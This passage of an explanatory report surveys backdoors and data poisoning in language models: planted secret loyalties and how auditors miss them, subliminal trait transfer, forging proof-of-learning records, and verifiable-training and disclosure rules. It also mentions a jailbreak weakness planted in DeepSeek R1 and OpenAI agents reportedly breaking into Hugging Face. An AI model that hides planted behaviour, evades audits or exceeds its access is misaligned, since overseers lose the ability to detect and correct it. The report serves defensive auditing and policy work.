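In *SilentCall*, as in the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the training data. Planting subtler behaviour seems to require more examples, which gives a data auditor more to find.

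Poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a weakness in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, through text in public code repositories. The weakness let users get past the model's safety rules.

### What a poisoner cannot hide

Poisoning is easier than the cryptographic methods, but Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that it can't offer the same protection. Poisoned examples teach a model a rule for telling triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who runs the same training procedure on as many labelled examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoner can't install it.

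Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in training, the results on new sequences were:

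| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

A guess would be right half the time. Under the hard rule, the models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, but an outside auditor usually starts with none. Kaneko's defender could find triggers made of a few phrases by searching the backdoored model, but mostly failed when ten phrases had to appear together. Learning a known backdoor's rule is therefore feasible, but discovering the backdoor can still be very hard.

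The result also helps show why a training record is useful. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor enters through a channel other than the labels of poisoned data, such as the weights or the training randomness. If outsiders could confirm that the random numbers came from a source the developer did not control, and that each training step followed from the one before, a dishonest developer could no longer use most of those channels and would have to work mainly through the data, which auditors can at least read.

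### A trait that passes through numbers

Reading a model's training data may not be enough to find a planted behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with variations. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, even though its fine-tuning data never mentions them.

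The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues argue that in open models it is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each table of them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. A higher rank allows a more detailed correction.

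In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals before this training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, about 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, the figure fell from about 50 to 13 per cent when the model was tested with a blank prompt instead of the one used in training.

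These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to plant anything on purpose, at least in open models. They are weaker evidence about the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Even a fragile effect matters for documentation, because no reader could detect a preference for wolves by reading a list of numbers. A reader could see the risk immediately from a record of which model wrote the numbers and under what instructions. For text written by other models, the origin can therefore be more informative than the text itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from.

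### Auditors with more and less access

Auditors' success depends heavily on what the developer gives them. In 2025 Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. According to Lamerton and Roger, one successful method used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can often interpret. Asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. With one model and four teams, the game can't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

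In their own study, from May 2026, Lamerton and Roger planted the narrow loyalty in Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. At all three sizes, it appeared in about 70 per cent of the held-out conversations that should set it off. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician, so an ordinary user would be very unlikely to notice it.

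They then tried five scripted black-box methods, such as questioning the model directly or writing the beginning of its reply, and varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that sets off this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0–17% |

Each rate is for one combination of model and method and is based on 30 replies, so the best result was 5 replies out of 30. In the first three rows, seven models gave 3,150 replies with no detections. But the auditors used only ten prompts per method at each level and sampled each three times, so a more inventive auditor might have done better.

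After checking by hand, Lamerton and Roger found no false alarms when they ran these methods on the original Qwen models. False alarms were a bigger problem with Petri, an automated auditor that makes up scenarios and converses with the model. When given both the politician and the situation, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 per cent of its conversations with the smallest trained model. But it also got replies that looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations with the untrained version, which often went along with extreme requests whoever they favoured. With less information, Petri could not reliably distinguish trained models from untrained ones.

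An auditor who suspects something specific can do better by swapping in other names. With full information, the scripted methods brought out the behaviour in 18 per cent of replies for the right politician, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four others. But the auditor first has to think of the right politician and situation. Testing 200 politicians in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 400,000 conversations.

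The study did not test auditors who had the weights. Lamerton and Roger expect such auditors to do better, and cite earlier work in which a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activity, detected backdoors of a different kind. It is unknown whether probes would work on a model whose trainer had prepared for them.

### Looking for poison in the data

Auditors who could read the training data did much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained a model with 7 billion weights on each mix. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mix and asked it to rate how concerning they were on a scale of 1 to 5.

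| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appears when it should | Black-box detection, politician known | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0–3% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0–3% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Diluting the poisoned data did not clearly weaken the loyalty, and black-box methods still found almost nothing. The monitor found at least one poisoned conversation in every mix. Lamerton and Roger argue that one is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when the conversation shows an assistant encouraging political violence.

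The monitor also missed many of the poisoned conversations. Random samples of 100 from the three mixes would contain on average about 12, 6 and 3 of them, so it probably gave its top rating to fewer than half. Its false alarms, about 2 per cent of the ordinary conversations, are easy to handle in a sample of 100 but not in a full pretraining dataset. A monitor with the same error rates would flag about 3 million clean documents among the 155 million in the earlier example, and perhaps 100 of the 250 poisoned ones. A human reviewer would have to read some 30,000 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. Screening is therefore much more promising for the smaller datasets that developers use in fine-tuning.

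Screening training data works best on poisoned examples that look harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective.

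All of this assumes that auditors see the data the developer used. A developer who had planted a loyalty could remove the poisoned conversations before handing over the files, which would then pass any screening. To catch this, auditors would need either a way to prove which data produced the released model or reviewers inside the company who could see the original files.

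## 2021 to 2026: tying a training record to the released model

If a developer removes the poisoned examples from a training record, the record looks genuine but no longer describes the run that produced the released model. An outsider who repeats the training from the record will get different weights, but this doesn't prove that the record was altered, because repeated runs differ even when the record is accurate.

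Outsiders have to check whether the training record is true and whether the training it describes is harmless. Since 2021, researchers have developed several ways to check the first. A developer can start by publishing a hash of the dataset, a short value that serves as a commitment because nobody can change the file afterwards without changing the hash. But the hash of a clean file doesn't show that the developer trained on that file.

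### Saving weights along the way

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save the weights at regular intervals during training. The developer also logs the settings, the examples used at each step, and a hash of those examples. This record was mainly meant to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, but it can also show how a model was trained. To check the record, a verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set, and compares the result with the saved version. The two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference below a chosen tolerance.

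The weights have to be saved fairly often, because the error grows with the number of steps repeated. Jia and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers that trained for 78,000 steps. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two unrelated models. Repeating the smaller classifier's entire run gave an error of about 95 per cent of that distance, even with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order.

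The verifier saves work by repeating only the steps with the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a forged record is likely to contain big jumps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this shortcut lets a forger steer the verifier towards harmless steps.

The tolerance also helps a forger. Suppose the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1, and the forger claims that certain examples moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.55 when they barely move it. The verifier repeats the step and gets 0.50, which is within the tolerance, so the false step passes. A long chain of such steps can end at any weights the forger chooses. Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed little computation and worked across different settings of the method. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without understanding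 training better.

### Fixing the seed and the data order

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to take away two of the forger's freedoms. A forger can pick starting weights that are conveniently close to the final ones, and can invent or reorder examples so that they push the weights in the right direction. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the random seed from the data:

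s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Public random number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one example changes the seed, the starting weights and the whole order. So if a developer deletes poisoned examples after training, the order prescribed by the remaining dataset no longer matches the one that produced the saved weights.

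The number r lets an honest trainer try several seeds, but it also gives a dishonest one about 4.3 billion choices. Shuffling the original list of examples would give more. The trainer has to train a model to see each seed's effect, which limits how many they can test. Public randomness, drawn after the developer has committed to the dataset, would remove the choice.

The verifier also needs a way to check, with little computation, that the saved weights came from the stated data. Choi and colleagues found that language models temporarily memorise recent training examples. They measure this by subtracting the model's error on a training example from its average error on text kept out of training. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then slowly shrinks. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way adds about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed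 for the training run.

The same effect reveals examples that the trainer skipped but claims to have used. The verifier measures the jumps for text kept out of training and finds the level that separates the lowest 10 per cent from the rest. Text the model has trained on rarely falls below that level. If the trainer skipped half of a segment, that half behaves like the unused text, so at least 5 per cent of the segment should fall below the level. If only 1 per cent does, the trainer skipped at most about 10 per cent. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the test could distinguish honest training from a run that skipped 5 per cent of a segment.

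Secretly added data are harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples that nobody has disclosed. Large additions make the weights change more than usual between two checkpoints, and rerunning that segment of training exposes them. But the trainer can hide the change by skipping a similar amount of declared data, and a small addition in a few segments goes undetected anyway. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues total about 420,000 tokens. They would fit into a single step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which used 491,520 tokens in each of its 18,000 steps.

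### Why repeated training gives different weights

Small additions can hide in the tolerance because verifiers usually can't reproduce the weights exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

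A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently, so rounding can give slightly different totals. Each training step builds on the previous one, so these differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software and seed. The three versions had different weights, and their accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent.

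Their remedy is to calculate with 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer of the network. Results from different chips first differ in the last few digits, so rounding removes nearly all of the differences. Rounding can fail when a value lies close to halfway between two rounded values. If both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.501 while the auditor gets 2.499, the trainer rounds to 3 and the auditor to 2.

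The trainer therefore logs rounding directions for the auditor to copy. In this example the log entry is "up", so the auditor also gets 3. The log has to leave out values that are already close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 2.001 and the auditor gets 1.999, copying "down" would give the auditor 1, whereas ordinary rounding gives both of them 2.

With these logs, the weights matched exactly on all three chips, for the full training of a classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is a bigger problem. The classifier's log takes up more than 90 megabytes per step, or about seven terabytes over the whole run, although the auditor needs only about 25 entries at each step.

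Exact matching makes disputes easy to settle. Both parties hash their weights at every checkpoint, then hash the hashes together in pairs until one is left. If their final hashes agree, so do all the checkpoints. If not, they compare hashes at the halfway point to learn which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat the process within that half. With a million checkpoints, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first one that differs. A judge can then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

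The logs give a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which chip the auditor will use can choose the rounding direction wherever the two chips would round differently, and 20 such choices in the last step alone allow about a million slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to install a chosen backdoor, because all of those models come from the approved data and settings. They are probably right, since the models would be almost identical, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

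### A run that anyone can replay

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided rounding logs in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every sum. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a software library that does this on every supported chip and also treats very small numbers the same way on each. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. The seed is 42, which is a kind of nothing-up-my-sleeve number because it is a favourite of programmers.

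They used the library to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as long as with standard software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much text as a comparable model from the Allen Institute for AI, and their model scored lower on most benchmarks.

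Replaying the whole run would take a single chip of the same type more than three and a half years, because the original run used 48 chips for nearly 28 days. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many auditors each check a few steps. Together they have to cover every step, because a typical step uses more than ten times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents, so a single unchecked step could contain them all. The library is also proprietary, so auditors use Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's work, although they could compare its arithmetic with that of other programs.

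### Checking while the model trains

An auditor can also check each training step as soon as the trainer finishes it. *Pots* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) saves time by recalculating the updates to only the last layers of the model. This works for a single step because each layer's update depends on the weights before that step, so the auditor can leave the other layers unchanged. Over several steps the method becomes less accurate, because the earlier layers should have changed too.

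A check took as little as a third of the time of a training step. In fine-tuning experiments on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, it usually exposed undeclared poisoned examples when they made up about 10 per cent of a batch. For one of the models, the auditor had to repeat a few more layers to detect them. An attacker who spread a few examples over many steps would stay well below that share. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer.

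In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's computer writes a signed entry for each step, containing a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each fingerprint mixes many weights, so a forger who alters only a few almost certainly changes it. Each entry also depends on the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder entries later. A checking program replays a random sample of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, all this added at most 19 per cent to the training time. A verifier can also ask whether the trainer used a particular text.

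Random replay works much better against large frauds than small ones. If the program replays 1 per cent of the steps, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being caught, but a trainer who falsifies one step has a 1 per cent chance. The checking program runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. Because it relies on this assumption, the guarantee is weaker than a mathematical proof.

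### Proofs that keep the training secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish hashes of its training data and model weights, then use such a proof to show that training on that data produced those weights, while keeping both secret.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fine-tuning followed a stated policy. The proof reveals only a few hashes and whether the policy was followed, and it fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden example, skips a step or changes a setting. But keeping the training data secret also protects a poisoner, because outsiders can't search it for poison.

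The main obstacle is how long the proofs take. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds for a similar task. Newer systems are much faster. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that one such system can prove a single fine-tuning step in about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. However, a frontier training run has a vast number of steps and involves a much larger model. These proof systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

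Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results, and the developer publishes these hashes too.
3. Devices that the auditor controls record hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines.
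4. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that the results match all the hashes.

The third part matters because a developer could otherwise make up a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. They estimate that the design would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Proportionally, this is far less than the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B, partly because the developer only has to get the same results on its own chips, not on every kind of chip.

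These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, and many leading developers rely on both.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by proving facts about the finished model rather than proving every training step. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer produces a proof based on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds. The method stops the trainer from swapping in a better-behaved model for the audit, but it doesn't show which data the trainer used. The audit would also miss a backdoor unless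 the auditor happened to choose a text containing its trigger.

### Signed lists and security chips

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes one for language models that lists the datasets, code, software versions, settings, seeds, chips and training logs. The developer signs the list and ties it to a hash of the released file. The signature shows who made the list and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest developer can sign a false list.

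*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has a training platform, rather than the developer, record what went into a model. Developers upload their data and settings, and the platform runs the job, hashes the files and signs the result. The recording adds almost no overhead. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, which prevents them from adding an unrecorded step but also from trying new methods. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, and a frontier developer would have to hand its training over to the platform's operator.

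A security chip could observe the training instead. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security that uses a chip already found in many servers. The chip hashes the computer's software as it starts up, then links the training code and data to the final weights in a certificate that is very hard to forge. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

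An AICert certificate can show that the developer added no undeclared data during fine-tuning, but the declared data may contain a backdoor. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They concede that the project has yet to address poisoned models and datasets.

Hardware records also depend on keeping the chip's secret key safe. Srivastava and colleagues warn that for one common type of secure hardware, an attacker who extracts one chip's key can destroy the guarantee for everyone. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that can certify what the AI chip does. Tampering with the case would wipe the keys. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions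 may have to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think special chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

The methods that researchers have built or designed in detail compare as follows:

| Method | Largest model tested | What outsiders must trust | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | About 23 million weights | The verifier | Data and weights, except from the verifier |
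| Proof-of-training-data | 1 billion | The verifier | Data and weights, except from the verifier |
| Rounding logs | 117 million | At least one auditor | Data and weights, except from auditors |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | 1.5 billion | The auditor | Data and weights, except from the auditor |
| OPEN-1B | 1.6 billion | Gensyn's library, and auditors to cover every step | Nothing |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine | The training method and some of the data |
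| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | None | The traffic recorders and the cryptography | Data, weights and architecture |
| AIBoMGen | Small classifiers | The platform's operator | Files the developer doesn't share |
| AICert | Size not given | The security chip | Little so far, as it needs public data |

Nobody has used any of these methods on a frontier training run. The model in *Project Greenhouse* has 535 billion weights, more than 250 times as many as the largest model in the table. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that verifiable training works for models with about a billion weights but isn't yet efficient enough for frontier models.

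### A true record of a poisoned run

Even a perfect method would confirm only that the record is true. Suppose a bank trains a tiny model to judge loan applications. The model has two weights, a and b, and gives each application the score

a × income + b × code.

Income is 1 if it is high and −1 if it is low. Code is 1 if the application contains a certain reference number and 0 if it doesn't. The bank approves applications with a positive score. The target is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and the error is the target minus the score. Both weights start at 0, and after each example the program adds error × input to each weight. The full training record is:

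| Step | Income | Code | Target | Score | Error | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The final weights are a = 1 and b = 2. A high-income applicant scores 1 and gets the loan, while a low-income applicant scores −1 and doesn't. But a low-income applicant who includes the reference number scores −1 + 2 = 1 and also gets the loan.

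Anyone can repeat the three steps and get exactly these weights. The numbers are all whole, so there is no rounding, and every hash would match. The record accurately describes all three steps, including step 2, which plants a backdoor.

A reader can spot the odd example in a three-row table, but in a real dataset it might be one of hundreds of millions and look harmless.

A verified record still makes poisoning easier to trace, because the poisoned examples must stay in the data the developer committed to. If a user later notices that a strange reference number gets loans approved, an investigator with access to the data can search for that number and find the example that taught the model to respond to it.

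## 2018 to 2026: what developers must document, and who may read it

No law yet requires frontier developers, those that build the most capable models, to keep a verified training record, and such a record helps only the people who can read it. Developers base their current documentation on voluntary forms, which researchers began proposing in 2018, and more recently on a few laws. Some companies have also begun to let outside reviewers read material that the public can't see.

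### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists operating limits and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for AI training data. The first question on their form is why the dataset was created. The other questions are mostly factual and cover who created the dataset and who paid for it, what each entry contains, how the creators collected and cleaned the data, and whether they kept the raw version.

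*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short document to accompany a finished model. A model card describes the model's intended uses and gives test results, broken down by groups such as age or sex where relevant. Developers are supposed to explain why they chose particular tests and measures. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to give details of the training data, and settled for a minimal outline. A model card therefore explains hardly any of the choices the developer made in building the model.

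Both forms were meant to help honest developers warn users about bias and unsuitable uses. Neither includes a way to catch an author who leaves something out. Leading developers now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, but these mostly cover tests and usually describe the training data in a few paragraphs.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

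### The EU's file on design choices

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made some documentation compulsory for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and imposes further duties.

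A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model's main pretraining run, that gives

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24,

which is enough to count as a general-purpose model but well below the level for systemic risk. OPEN-1B, at about 4 × 10^21, falls outside the guidelines' threshold.

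The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the developer's technical file must contain. The most relevant item is a description of the design of the model and its training, with "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for". These correspond to the design criteria and design rationale for DES, which IBM and NSA refused to publish in the 1970s. The file must also give the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them. For models with systemic risk, it must describe the developer's tests, with their criteria and results, and any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

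But Annex XI lets developers describe the data without providing the data itself, code, seeds or checkpoints, so the documentation need not let anyone repeat the procedure. The developer also decides which choices are "key", and the level of detail depends on the model's size and risk. The form for the file in the Commission's voluntary code of practice recommends about 200 words on how and why the developer made its key choices, which would barely cover how the Olmo team chose a learning rate and grouped its benchmarks.

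A dishonest developer could fill in the form without lying. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training examples to make a model loyal to one politician. A developer could describe such a dataset as "60,000 conversations that teach the model how to handle political topics" and say it was included to improve how the model handles politics. A regulator would have to read the conversations to see the problem.

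The technical file is not public. The developer provides it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Companies that build on the model get a shorter document, set out in the Commission's *Annex XII*. It covers the model's tasks and permitted uses, among other things, but not the reasons for its design. Developers of open-source models don't have to write either document unless the model poses a systemic risk.

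The duty can also fail to cover the person who plants the behaviour. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on 60,000 conversations takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The summary that the public can read

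The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, even for open-source models. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains they took the most content from, which for most companies means the top 10 per cent. They describe private data only in general terms.

The summary is too coarse to reveal a small amount of poisoned data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed could come from a website far too small to be listed. The template is more useful for text that other AI models wrote, because developers must identify the models on the market that they used. But they don't have to disclose the instructions those models received, which a reader would need to spot a teacher model that someone had told to favour wolves or a politician.

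These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, the Commission has had this power for only four months, and the public still can't read the technical files that would show how seriously developers take the question about rationale.

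### California and New York

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The first, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also give reasons, by explaining how the datasets serve the system's purpose, though a sentence or two could satisfy this requirement. The AI company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets.

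The second law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many as Olmo 3's main run used. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures do not include the reasons for training choices. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

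New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements for large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Document | Main contents | Reasons it must give | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Facts about data and how they were collected | Why the dataset exists | Usually the public |
| Model card | Intended uses and test results | Why these tests and measures | Usually the public |
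| EU technical file | Facts, training methods and design targets | Key design choices | Regulators, on request |
| EU data summary | Main sources of data | None | The public |
| California's AB 2013 | Facts about datasets | How the data serve the system's purpose | The public |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety policies and risk assessments | None for training choices | The public, with redactions |

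The only document in the table that must explain how the developer designed the training is the one the public can't read.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have seen more than regulators require developers to publish. Their position resembles that of the Senate staff who examined classified papers about DES in 1978 and published their conclusion but not the evidence. The best-known reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

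Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. METR had access to an internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Some of the examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

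Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made small changes after the company commented but kept all their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its arguments but had little chance to find facts that Anthropic had left out.

This limitation can change a review's result. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that spring and would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion about automated research if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

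On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and states that METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

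Even without a veto, a company can remove most of the evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

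*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.3. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

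### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would also get employee-like access there. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. They publish separately, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each assessment:

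| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals |
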